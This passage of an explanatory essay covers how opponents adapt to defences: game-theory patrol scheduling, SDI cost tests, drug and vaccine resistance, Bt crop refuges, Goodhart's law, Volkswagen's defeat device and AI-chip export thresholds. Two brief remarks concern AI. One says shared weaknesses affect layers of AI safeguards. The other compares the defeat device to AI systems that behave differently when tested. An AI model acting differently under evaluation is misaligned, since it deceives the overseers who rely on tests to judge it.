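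Echevarria also doubts that opponents change their methods as readily as the theory requires. American officials had claimed that the strength of US conventional forces was driving enemies towards guerrilla war and terrorism. He replies that most of them were using such methods well before the 1991 Gulf War made American superiority obvious. Groups like al-Qaeda and the Colombian FARC had organised themselves around irregular fighting and could not easily give it up. He finds that opponents rarely shift from one kind of war to another but often adjust within the same kind.

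This narrows Luttwak's claim but doesn't refute it. The Luftwaffe went through three guidance systems in about a year but remained a night-bombing force. It could change systems by re-equipping and retraining some of its crews, but it would have had to become a different air force to fight another kind of war. The defender should therefore be sceptical of predictions that the opponent will transform itself.

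### The two roads

Luttwak illustrates his theory with a general who can attack along a good road or a bad one. The bad road will tire his troops and damage his vehicles, but it is the better choice because the enemy expects him on the good road and blocks it. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book for Reason, the business scholar Steven Postrel points out that the general gives up fighting power on the harder route in exchange for surprise.

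Postrel also raises the objection that a defender who knows the argument too will guard the bad road. That makes the good road attractive again, and the reasoning seems never to end. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on each other, offers a solution. Each side can choose at random, with odds that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its plan. Such a pair of plans is called an equilibrium.

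Suppose the attacker gains 10 if he gets through on the good road, 6 if he gets through on the bad road, and nothing if he meets the guard. The defender can guard only one road a day and wants to minimize the attacker's gain. Let p be the share of days the defender guards the good road.

Average gain by the good road = 10 × (1 − p)

Average gain by the bad road = 6 × p

An attacker who knows p will take whichever road pays better.

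| Share of days on the good road | Gain by the good road | Gain by the bad road | What the defender concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The defender does best when the attacker's expected gain is the same on both roads. Setting 10 × (1 − p) equal to 6 × p gives p = 10/16, so he should guard the good road on 62.5% of days, and he then concedes 3.75 on average. Always guarding the good road concedes 6, so mixing reduces the loss by more than a third with the same number of guards. Mixing can help even if the odds are somewhat wrong, since a defender who guards the good road on 80% of days still does better than one who always guards it.

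The attacker has to vary his route too. If he always took the same road, the defender would learn to guard it. His best plan is to take the good road 37.5% of the time and the bad road 62.5%. He uses the bad road more often, as Luttwak said he should, but neither general has a reason to keep reversing his decision.

The guard can let the attacker know the odds, since both roads give the attacker 3.75, but must keep each day's choice of road secret. Kerckhoffs made the same distinction for ciphers between a public design and a secret key. Here the odds are the design and each day's draw is the key. A guard who prefers the good road in bad weather, or never takes the same road three days running, makes the draw partly predictable.

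The calculation depends on the defender knowing what each road is worth to the attacker. Suppose he believes the bad road is worth 6 when it is worth 8. If he still guards the good road on 62.5% of days, the attacker takes the bad road every time and gains 5 on average. With the right figure, the defender would have guarded the good road on about 56% of days and conceded 4.4. His error adds about 0.6 to the attacker's average gain, but he still concedes much less than the 8 he would have conceded by always guarding the good road.

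Holding the attacker to an average gain of 3.75 may be little comfort if a single success is a catastrophe, because the attacker still gains the full 6 or 10 on days when the guard is on the wrong road. Randomising also works only among the routes the defender knows about. X-Gerät was in effect a third road, and no way of dividing effort between the old ones would have stopped it. Postrel's equilibrium answers Luttwak well while the available methods stay the same, but an invention starts the cycle again.

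### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport could not cover all of its entrance roads and terminals at once, and anyone planning an attack could watch their patrols beforehand. In 2007 the police began using software called ARMOR, which chose at random when to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads and which terminals to patrol with dogs (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*).

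ARMOR was more likely to send police to some places than others. Police supplied estimates of how much damage an attack on each target would do and how much an attacker would want to carry it out. The program looked for the odds that would leave the police best off against an attacker who had studied those odds and picked his best target. It also allowed for several types of attacker with different aims, because the police could not know which type they faced.

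Pita and colleagues found that ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules that treated all targets alike. They tested this inside the model, using the same kind of estimates that the program used to make its choices, so the result shows that weighted odds beat equal odds if those estimates and the model of the attacker are roughly right. The test did not measure whether the airport suffered fewer attacks, and attacks on any one airport are so rare that a count of them could hardly have shown a difference. The police kept using the system, which shows at least that they found random schedules practical.

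### Nitze's tests for missile defence

Randomising makes better use of a fixed number of guards. If the attacker can keep buying more attacks, the outcome also depends on how much each side must spend to keep up.

This was the central question about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the programme President Reagan announced in March 1983 to develop defences against Soviet nuclear missiles. In a February 1985 speech, Paul Nitze, Reagan's chief arms control adviser, set out conditions for deploying these defences. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of his biography *America's Cold Warrior*, lists three: the defences had to work, survive an attack on themselves, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that the United States could add to them for less than the Soviet Union would have to spend to overcome the addition.

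The first test concerns effectiveness, and the other two concern robustness. The Soviet Union could attack the satellites meant to stop its missiles, just as PIRA had bombed a forensic laboratory. It could also build more missiles.

The State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) explained why the administration cared about the last two tests. A defence that could not survive an attack would tempt the other side to strike it first in a crisis. If the defence was cheap to overcome, the other side would be encouraged to build more weapons, and the United States might face more warheads than before. The department called the cost test "much more than an economic argument", because it was meant to remove the Soviet motive for an arms race.

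The test relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a unit of defence with the opponent's cost of cancelling it. *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense* defines the ratio for missiles as the defender's cost of destroying one missile divided by the attacker's cost of deploying one more. If the ratio is below 1, the defender can keep up while spending less than the attacker. If it is 3, the defender must spend three billion dollars to counter each billion the attacker spends.

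Officials began to loosen the tests within months, changing "survivable" to "reasonably survivable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Standards for 'Star Wars' Modified*. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, said that a defence should not be ruled out even if it cost twice as much as the offence. An unnamed State Department official argued that the United States was richer than the Soviet Union and could afford an unfavourable cost ratio. Nitze said he disagreed with that official.

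The two men were partly answering different questions. The official was right that the break-even point depends on wealth, since a country with three times its rival's budget can in principle sustain a ratio of almost 3. But Nitze wanted the Soviet Union to decide that adding warheads was pointless. A Soviet planner who knew that each rouble spent on warheads cost the Americans several roubles' worth of defence would have good reason to keep adding them, even if the Americans could pay.

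### Could SDI pass?

The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) argued that missile defence could be cheaper than offence. The foundation, a conservative research organisation, accepted that offence had probably been cheaper in the late 1960s. But it said that computing and communications had since become much cheaper, and that a missile defence needed far more of both than a missile did. It also said that missiles were already so accurate that better electronics could improve them little.

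It also argued that the Soviet countermeasures would be expensive. A faster-burning rocket would give the defence less time to hit it, but it would need more fuel and so carry fewer warheads. The weight of shielding would also reduce the number of warheads. Most existing Soviet missiles could not take these changes, so the Soviet Union would have to build an almost entirely new force, which would take at least ten years. If the defence hit a missile soon after launch, one shot would destroy all its warheads.

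In *Star Wars*, Donohue (1994) describes a RAND study he led between 1984 and 1986 to estimate the ratio. His team used engineering data from the companies developing the parts to work out the costs of two designs, one with only rocket interceptors and one that added lasers in space. They then simulated Soviet attacks, assuming that the Soviet Union would respond mainly by adding warheads, with only minor changes to its missiles, and that the American sensors could tell real warheads from light decoys.

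Even with these favourable assumptions, the ratio was between 1.5 and 5.8. It was highest when the defence had the most ambitious goals, such as protecting 90% of the value of the targets under attack. The first interceptors are relatively good value because the defender can choose the easiest shots, but the last few warheads are much harder to stop.

The team's later work found that only making the interceptors much lighter might make a defence in space cheap enough. Launching a kilogram into the necessary orbit cost about $5,300 on the space shuttle, and planners hoped future rockets would bring this below $2,000. The programme moved towards small interceptors, which became known as "brilliant pebbles". Donohue remained very unsure whether even these would achieve a favourable ratio.

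Donohue's estimates are stronger evidence than Heritage's, because he priced whole systems while Heritage mostly pointed to falling prices for components. Heritage was right that technology could change the answer, and Donohue's designs used only technology that laboratories were already investigating in 1984. But he left out most of the cleverer Soviet countermeasures, which would have raised his figures. Supporters of SDI accused RAND of bias, and Donohue is defending his own work. He reports, though, that the results seemed to influence where the programme spent its money.

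Congress's technical advisers had doubts about the other two tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) estimated that a first version might destroy anything from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them. It considered ground-based nuclear weapons a serious threat to the satellites, especially if the Soviet Union launched many of them with decoys. The SDI organisation replied that it could protect the satellites adequately.

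The office did see a use for an imperfect defence. The defender could concentrate its interceptors on some targets and hide its choice from the attacker, much as the general's opponent varies the road he guards. This might save a useful share of certain military sites, and SDI officials argued that a Soviet planner who could not count on destroying them would be less likely to attack.

People also disagreed about what Nitze intended. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, said that Nitze had written the tests to kill SDI. General William Burns, who had worked with Nitze, said they were meant to stop the country from deploying a system before anyone knew whether it would work. The tests could have either effect, depending on what the research found.

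The United States never deployed the system, so nobody learned how the Soviet Union would have responded to deployment. The CIA (1987) reported that the Soviet Union had increased some research but, as far as the agency knew, had not begun any major new weapons programmes in response. Soviet leaders seemed to think they could wait for the five-year plan that started in 1991. A new missile force costs far more than a cycling team's switch to blood transfusions, so military planners have good reason to wait until they know what they must defeat.

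### Cheap drones and expensive missiles

Cheap attack drones have revived a problem of missile defence, that shooting down a weapon can cost far more than building it. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO fighters shot down several of them. Many were Gerberas, simple foam and plywood aircraft that Russia often uses as decoys. Common estimates put a Gerbera at around $10,000. An AIM-9X, a typical short-range missile for NATO fighters, costs more than $400,000, at least 40 times as much, before counting the cost of flying the fighters.

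Shooting down a single drone with a $400,000 missile may still be sensible, because a drone that hits a power station can do far more damage than the missile costs. The ratio of the missile's price to the drone's matters when the attacker can send hundreds of drones a night and the defender has a limited stock of missiles.

Ukraine, which faces attacks on that scale, increasingly uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. The larger Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each. If an interceptor costs $5,000, Ukraine can use up to four on the cheapest Shahed without spending more than Russia did. Russia has since introduced faster, jet-powered versions, which are harder for the interceptors to catch.

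## Why does resistance defeat most drugs and few vaccines?

British intelligence had to work out how Knickebein guided German bombers before anyone could jam it. Bacteria and viruses cannot study a drug in this way, yet they have evolved resistance to the great majority of drugs, though rarely to vaccines.

In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (2017), the biologists David Kennedy and Andrew Read write that six years after penicillin's introduction, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. Most human vaccines, by contrast, have protected people for decades, and smallpox vaccination worked long enough to eradicate the virus.

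The six-year figure for penicillin needs correcting because it does not describe the whole country. It comes from a 1949 paper whose samples were from a single British hospital, according to *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern* (Kennedy and Read, 2018). Penicillin resistance did spread quickly, so the contrast between drugs and vaccines stands.

Kennedy and Read attribute the difference to when a treatment acts and how many parts of the microbe it attacks. The type of microbe alone doesn't explain it. Most drugs target bacteria, but resistance to drugs against influenza, a virus, also appeared within a few years of their approval, and several vaccines against bacteria have met no resistance at all.

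### Acting before the population grows

An infection usually starts with a few microbes, which multiply for hours or days before the patient feels ill. Every round of copying can produce mutations. Most patients take a drug only once they have symptoms, when the microbe population is enormous, already varied and able to infect other people. A vaccine prepares the immune system before infection, so the body attacks the microbes while they are still few.

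Early action also makes slight resistance less useful. In a patient who takes a drug late, a partly resistant strain survives a little longer and may infect someone else. In a vaccinated person, the same strain may never become numerous enough to spread, and so gain nothing from being slightly harder to kill. This matters because full resistance often develops from partial resistance.

Vaccines can greatly reduce the number of pathogens. Measles vaccination cut the amount of virus in infected monkeys at least a thousandfold, and whooping cough vaccination led to 85% less transmission from people who caught the disease anyway.

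Timing seems to matter for drugs too. HIV routinely evolves resistance to zidovudine when infected patients take it alone. But when health workers took zidovudine soon after exposure, it reduced their risk of infection fivefold, which left fewer infections in which resistance could arise. Kennedy and Read add that preventive use can backfire once a resistant strain is circulating, because it gives that strain an advantage in everyone who takes the drug.

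### Attacking several targets at once

A drug often blocks one step in one chemical process, so a single mutation may defeat it. A vaccine usually exposes the immune system to several of the microbe's proteins, each with several places where antibodies can attach. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person may carry about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A variant that escapes one person's antibodies may still be vulnerable to another's.

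In the laboratory, the measles virus readily escapes a single type of antibody. But it may need at least five new mutations in one of its proteins to escape the mixture of antibodies that people produce, according to Day, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) in *Pathogen evolution during vaccination campaigns*. They suggest this may be one reason decades of vaccination have produced no resistant measles.

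Doctors can get a similar effect by giving several drugs together, as they do for HIV and tuberculosis. Suppose an infection contains 10 billion microbes, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of being resistant to drug A. The expected number of resistant microbes is

10,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 100

If treatment also includes drug B, and resistance to it has the same odds but requires a different mutation, the chance that one microbe has both mutations is 1 in 100 million multiplied by 1 in 100 million, or 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). With 10 billion microbes per infection, about one infection in a million would contain a microbe resistant to both drugs.

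Early action improves these odds further. The lower rows of the table assume that it keeps the population a thousand times smaller.

| Treatment | Microbes present | Expected number resistant to the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One drug, late | 10 billion | 100 |
| Two drugs, late | 10 billion | 0.000001 |
| One drug, early | 10 million | 0.1 |
| Two drugs, early | 10 million | 0.000000001 |

The figures are illustrative, and multiplying the two chances is valid only if they are independent, meaning that a microbe resistant to A is no more likely than any other to resist B. Suppose instead that one microbe in a trillion has a mutation that keeps both drugs out of the cell. About one infection in a hundred would then contain a doubly resistant microbe, 10,000 times as many as before. A shared weakness can therefore be very rare and still cause nearly all the failures. Shared weaknesses also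 affect layers of AI safeguards.

The drugs must also act at the same time. If the patient takes only drug A, about 100 microbes survive. If these grow back to 10 billion before the doctor switches to B, every microbe in the new population resists A, and about 100 of them also resist B. The patient has then taken both drugs with almost none of the benefit of combining them. Kennedy and Read report that combinations work best when patients follow the treatment fully.

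### Vaccines that met resistance

Kennedy and Read tested their explanation against the known failures, and found that each vaccine lacked early action, multiple targets or both.

Marek's disease is a viral disease of chickens that causes tumours and paralysis. Before the first vaccines in 1970, outbreaks often wiped out whole flocks. The vaccines prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, so it could keep evolving in vaccinated birds. Outbreaks in vaccinated flocks began within a decade, and two generations of vaccine became less effective.

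The new strains cause more severe disease in unvaccinated birds. Normally a virus that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, but vaccination keeps the bird alive and infectious. Day and colleagues report that these strains spread better from vaccinated chickens than from unvaccinated ones. Virus recovered from archaeological chicken bones confirms that the disease has become much more dangerous over the past thousand years, according to the *Darwin review*, an article on how pathogens evolve to do more harm. For unvaccinated chickens, the vaccines seem to have left a stronger opponent, as RAND feared some counter-terrorism measures would.

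Marek's disease may be unusual in this respect. *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* points out that microbes usually become resistant to drugs by escaping their action, without growing any faster. Such resistance need not make the microbes more harmful.

In 2017, Kennedy and Read concluded that one mutation could defeat many parts of the immune response at once. Their example was *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that infects farmed salmon and trout. Outbreaks in vaccinated fish involved a form without a flagellum, the whip-like tail that the bacterium uses to swim. This form had arisen four times, each time through a single mutation affecting the same process.

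Their 2018 review makes this example much less certain. One vaccine protected fish less well against a tailless strain than against an ordinary one, but another gave the opposite result. A separate study found no consistent link between the tail and protection. Antibodies to the bacterium's cell wall also provide almost all of the fish's protection, and the cell wall need not differ between the two strains.

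The vaccine against the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, has a similar weakness. The antibodies it produces all target the sugar capsule around the cell. One strain acquired another strain's genes for a different capsule, and so avoided every antibody aimed at its old one. The evidence comes from surveillance, since nobody has tested this directly in vaccinated people.

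The vaccine also covered only seven of more than 90 capsule types, so types it didn't target could spread in place of those it suppressed. Kennedy and Read (2020), in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, therefore added a third condition for a lasting vaccine, that it must protect against all types already in circulation.

### Resistance and lasting benefits

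The chart in Kennedy and Read's 2017 paper shows the date of the first reported resistance to each drug or vaccine. According to its caption, substantial health gains continued after that date in every case. So the chart compares how soon resistance appeared, which can be very different from how long a drug or vaccine stayed useful.

A 2018 review examined six suspected cases of vaccine resistance, three in people and three in animals. Four had usable figures on disease in the United States, and in all four, disease remained below its level before vaccination. Improvements other than vaccination may have contributed to the declines. Whooping cough increased again, but researchers disagree about how much of the increase is due to bacterial evolution.

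A vaccine that no longer stops infection may still prevent serious illness, so it can keep much of its value. Vaccinated chickens infected with the newer Marek's strains still did better than unvaccinated chickens infected with the older ones. A drug, however, can lose all its benefit for a patient whose infection is resistant.

When vaccine resistance does matter, it is harder to correct than drug resistance. A doctor can prescribe a different drug, but people must receive a vaccine well before they are exposed to the disease. If a resistant strain spreads in the meantime, a health service may have to vaccinate a whole population again. It may also need a new vaccine. For example, an updated pneumococcal vaccine in 2010 covered six more types of the bacterium and prevented about 30,000 additional cases of serious disease in three years.

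The good record of vaccines may partly reflect which diseases have vaccines. HIV varies so much that developers have struggled to make a vaccine against it, so it adds to the record of resistance to drugs but not to vaccines. Kennedy and Read acknowledge that developers may have succeeded mainly against pathogens with little capacity to change. They reply that early action and multiple targets might also explain that pattern, but the possibility is still a reason not to assume the next vaccine will last as long as the measles vaccine has.

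COVID-19 gave them a chance to make the assessment in advance. In 2020 they proposed using samples that vaccine trials were already collecting. Blood samples could show how many parts of the virus each person's immune system attacked, and swabs could show how much virus vaccinated people still carried. Researchers could also compare the genes of viruses from vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, since a consistent difference would suggest that resistance was already emerging. The proposal was meant to show how long a working vaccine might last, without delaying its use.

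By 2022 the evidence suggested that COVID-19 vaccines did not reliably keep virus levels too low for it to spread, so Day and colleagues expected the virus to adapt further. The Omicron variants seemed better suited to people with immunity than earlier variants. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because by then many people had acquired immunity through infection, which also favours variants that can evade immunity. The earlier Alpha and Delta variants would have spread even without vaccines.

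### Refuges for susceptible insects

Farmers use another approach: they expect resistant insects to appear and try to reduce the advantage that resistance gives them. Since 1996 many farmers have grown Bt crops, which make insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. They also plant refuges, which are areas of ordinary plants where insects without resistance can survive.

Refuges work best when an insect needs two copies of a resistance gene, one from each parent, to survive on the crop. Suppose one insect in a million has both copies, so a population of 100 million contains 100 resistant insects. If Bt crops cover all the land, only those 100 survive, and they mate with each other and produce only resistant offspring. If a fifth of the land is refuge, about 20 million insects survive there, and a resistant insect will almost always mate with a susceptible one. Their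 offspring have only one copy and die if they feed on the Bt crop.

Resistance often has a drawback as well. Resistant insects may grow or reproduce less well than susceptible ones on the ordinary plants in the refuge. The farmer accepts some damage there to make the crop's protection last longer, giving up some effectiveness for durability.

The pink bollworm is a moth whose caterpillars feed inside cotton bolls. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares its history in three countries.

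| Country | Ordinary cotton | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Arizona) | More than 25% of cotton land from 1996 to 2005 | No loss of protection, and later eradication |
| China (Yangtze valley) | About 13% of cotton land from 2007 to 2009, then many fields with about 25% ordinary plants | A small rise in resistance, then a return to susceptibility |
| India | Farmers did not comply with a rule requiring at least 20% | Widespread resistance, even to cotton with two Bt proteins by 2015 |

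Resistance involved the same genes in all three countries, so Fabrick and colleagues attribute the different results to farming practice. That is plausible, but the American eradication programme also released large numbers of sterile moths, and from 2006 it let Arizona farmers stop planting refuges. In China, farmers bought the mixed seed because it was cheaper and gave better yields, and it helped against resistance by accident.

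A second Chinese case, the cotton bollworm, was a harder test. In this related pest, one copy of a resistance mutation gives substantial protection, so mating with susceptible insects should help much less. In *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that the mutation's share of gene copies in northern China rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016. They expected it to keep rising quickly, but it was still 10% in 2020.

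Over the same period, farmers had replaced much of their cotton with corn and other crops that the insect also eats but that contain no Bt protein. Guan and colleagues calculated that refuges had grown from an average of 66% of the insect's effective habitat before 2016 to 85% afterwards. A simulation that included refuges predicted that the mutation would be at 13% in 2020, while one without them put it above 75% by 2007. The simulations show that refuges could have stopped the rise, but don't prove that they did. Changes in insecticide spraying did not explain why the rise stopped.

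Results are mixed for crops engineered to kill insect pests. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) examined 73 cases, each covering one pest, one country and one Bt protein. By 2020, resistance had reduced the crop's protection in 26 of them, up from three in 2005. Another 17 showed early signs of resistance, and 30 showed no change.

### When combinations arrive too late

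Some Bt crops contain two or more proteins, for the same reason that doctors combine drugs. In the combinations used against corn rootworms, beetles whose larvae eat corn roots, one part had already failed. Seed companies first sold the proteins against rootworm one at a time. Every later commercial combination included at least one of those earlier proteins, according to *Characterizing the sublethal effects of SmartStax PRO dietary exposure*.

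Gassmann, Brenizer and colleagues (2025) found in *Sequential evolution of resistance by western corn rootworm to multiple Bacillus thuringiensis* that rootworms became resistant to one protein and then to another, and substantially damaged corn containing both. This closely resembles the case of the patient who took drug A first and drug B later.

Newer corn combines Bt proteins with RNA interference, which uses the insect's own genetic machinery against it. Tabashnik and Carrière (2025), in *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*, found more root damage to this corn where rootworms already resisted the Bt proteins. When a new defence is added to a defeated one, most of the protection must come from the new one.

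Refuges also depend on cooperation, since a farmer who plants one bears the damage while neighbours share the benefit. The economist David Hennessy makes this point in Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025), though he adds that many farmers use more Bt corn than is good even for their own profits. A 2024 survey of 250 Spanish growers of Bt corn suggests farmers can comply. In it, 97% said they followed the refuge rules, according to EFSA's *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, though 46 of the farmers had farms too small for the rules to apply.

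### Opponents who can prepare

Much of the protection described here depends on microbes and insects being unable to plan. A bacterium that resists only drug A dies when the patient takes A and B together, so its resistance to A is lost. A person, however, can write down a way around one defence and then start work on the next.

Suppose an opponent faces two defences, and one try in a hundred gets past each. If he must beat both in the same attempt and learns only whether the whole attempt worked, he will need about 10,000 attempts on average. If he can work on each separately, he will need about 100 for each, or 200 altogether, so the second defence doubles his work instead of multiplying it by a hundred.

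Early action also gives less protection against human opponents than against viruses. A virus produces new variants only while it is multiplying, so keeping infections small limits how many it can produce. But an army that captures an enemy's cipher machine can study it at home for as long as it likes, and the enemy may never know.

Human opponents have the disadvantage of getting far fewer trials than microbes. A single infection may contain 10 billion microbes, each a separate trial of a slightly different design, whereas a terrorist group can carry out only a few attacks. But one group can sometimes copy another's solution instead of finding its own.

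## What happens when the opponent is a regulated firm?

Unlike a bacterium exposed to a drug, a firm can read a new rule before it takes effect and pay engineers and lawyers to find the cheapest way to comply. It can also lobby for a different rule. But because a firm seeks profit rather than harm, a well-chosen rule can make a harmless response the most profitable one.

### Kane, Goodhart and Lucas

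From the 1930s, US regulators limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits. When inflation rose in the 1970s, bank savings lost value. Investment firms offered savers money market funds, which lent for short periods at market rates and were not subject to the limits. The funds grew from about $4 billion at the end of 1977 to more than $180 billion four years later. Congress began to phase out the limits in 1980.

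The economist Edward Kane called this pattern the regulatory dialectic. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011), he describes regulation as the thesis, avoidance and lobbying as the antithesis, and re-regulation as the synthesis, which firms then begin to resist. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), he had hypothesized that bank managers adapt faster than the agencies that supervise them, and that rapid change in markets and technology makes the firms faster still and the agencies slower. He offered this hypothesis to explain two decades of American banking, but did not measure how long either side took to adapt.

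Central banks had noticed a fairly steady relationship between the amount of money in the economy and how the economy behaved, so they began to set targets for money. The relationship then broke down. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He called this a humorous, throwaway line in a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018). He also acknowledged there that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationship anyway, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

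A comparison across countries supports him. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes work by Andersen in 1985 on several developed economies. In each one, the measure of money that the central bank targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the measures it did not target. The oil shock does not easily explain this difference, because it affected every measure at once, but central banks may have chosen targets that were already unusual.

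Robert Lucas was criticising the people who forecast what a policy will do. Their models had the form

next state = F(present state, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for numbers estimated from past behaviour, such as how much of a pay rise people spend. Forecasters changed the policy and kept θ fixed. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976, objected that θ describes decisions people made while expecting the old policy. A new policy changes what they expect and therefore changes θ, so a model can forecast the next quarter well and still be useless for comparing policies.

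One of his examples concerns the belief that higher inflation permanently raises output. A seller sees the price of his own goods rise but can't tell whether all prices are rising too. He produces more only to the extent that he thinks his goods have become relatively more valuable. The share of a surprise price rise that he treats as a real gain is

s = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is how much individual prices vary and σ² is how unpredictable the general price level is. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, s is 0.8. If a government then uses surprise inflation so often that σ² rises to 16, s falls to 0.2, and each surprise produces a quarter of the extra output it used to. Inflation that everybody expects produces none. A forecaster working from the early figures would have recommended a policy that destroyed the pattern he was relying on.

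The problems Goodhart, Lucas and Kane described can occur separately, though people often treat them as one. Suppose a regulator limits what cars may emit in a laboratory test because cars that are clean in the laboratory have usually been clean on the road. Goodhart's problem arises if manufacturers design for the test and its results become a less reliable guide to emissions on the road. An official who forecasts next decade's air quality from how manufacturers behaved before the limit is making the mistake Lucas described, even if no manufacturer ever breaks a rule. Kane's dialectic begins when the regulator changes the test and the manufacturers change their cars again.

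### Volkswagen's defeat device

American regulators approved new cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory and measuring the exhaust. The test followed a fixed schedule of speeds, which every manufacturer knew in advance. The limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and damage the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile.

Volkswagen wrote engine software that detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The steering wheel was a useful sign because it stays still when a car is tested on rollers, even though the wheels are turning. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the road then reached 10 to 40 times the permitted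 level. Regulators call such software a defeat device. AI systems that behave differently when tested raise a similar problem.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, was not looking for fraud when it made the discovery. It hoped to show Europeans that diesel cars could meet strict American limits, and paid West Virginia University to drive three diesels in 2013 with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that the equipment was not at fault and that a diesel could be clean on the road. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in a California state laboratory.

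Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars in December 2014. California tested some of the repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the limit on the road. The company admitted what the software did in September 2015, but only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and Volkswagen had been selling them in the United States since the 2009 model year.

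The problem in Europe went beyond Volkswagen. In 2016 the UK Department for Transport tested popular diesel cars on the road and found that those approved under the latest standard, Euro 6, emitted an average of 500 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, against a laboratory limit of 80. The department found no other manufacturer using software like Volkswagen's, but many engines reduced their pollution controls in cool air, which they did not encounter in the warm laboratory. Manufacturers produced much of the gap by designing for a known test, without trying to detect when a car was being tested.

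From September 2017, the European Union also required new models to pass a 90- to 120-minute test on public roads in ordinary traffic. It initially let them exceed the laboratory limit, then reduced the amount by which they could exceed it.

| Diesel cars on the road | NOx (mg/km) | Multiple of the laboratory limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK tests in 2016, average for Euro 6 | 500 | 6.3 |
| Ceiling for new models from September 2017 | 168 | 2.1 |
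| Ceiling for new models from January 2020 | 114 | 1.43 |
| Ceiling for new models from September 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |

The ceilings are legal limits and don't measure what the average car emits. They also apply only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can still design cars for those ranges. But a manufacturer can't program a car in advance for a specific trip through real traffic, and it is much harder to make a car run clean only during testing when the test is a two-hour drive on the road.

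### Chip thresholds and the chips beneath them

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, wanted to slow China's military use of AI and supercomputers (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). BIS had to describe the chips in numbers, and manufacturers could design around each number.

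A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two limits. One was a data transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The other was a processing score of 4,800. This score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, produced the A800 and H800 for China, cutting their transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second without changing their AI processing speed.

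A year later BIS stopped using transfer rate as a criterion. It said chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications, according to Export Compliance Daily. The new rule covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered weaker chips with enough performance per square millimetre, to stop manufacturers from selling one large chip as several small ones. With some exceptions, the thresholds for these chips were a TPP of 2,400 at a density of 1.6, or 1,600 at a density of 3.2.

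Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both thresholds. The rules did not count memory speed, so Nvidia was able to give the H20 faster memory than the H100, the chip the rules were meant to keep out of China. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters.

BIS had tried to prevent this. Sellers of some chips just below the main limits had to notify the agency before selling them, an arrangement that Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls a "gray zone". The H20 fell below the notification threshold too. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or transfer speeds, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. By July the government had said it would grant the licences.

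| Rule | What it counted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Transfer rate of 600 GB/s and TPP of 4,800, both required | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | TPP and density | H20, with less processing and fast memory |
| April 2025 | H20's memory and transfer speeds | Reversal within months |
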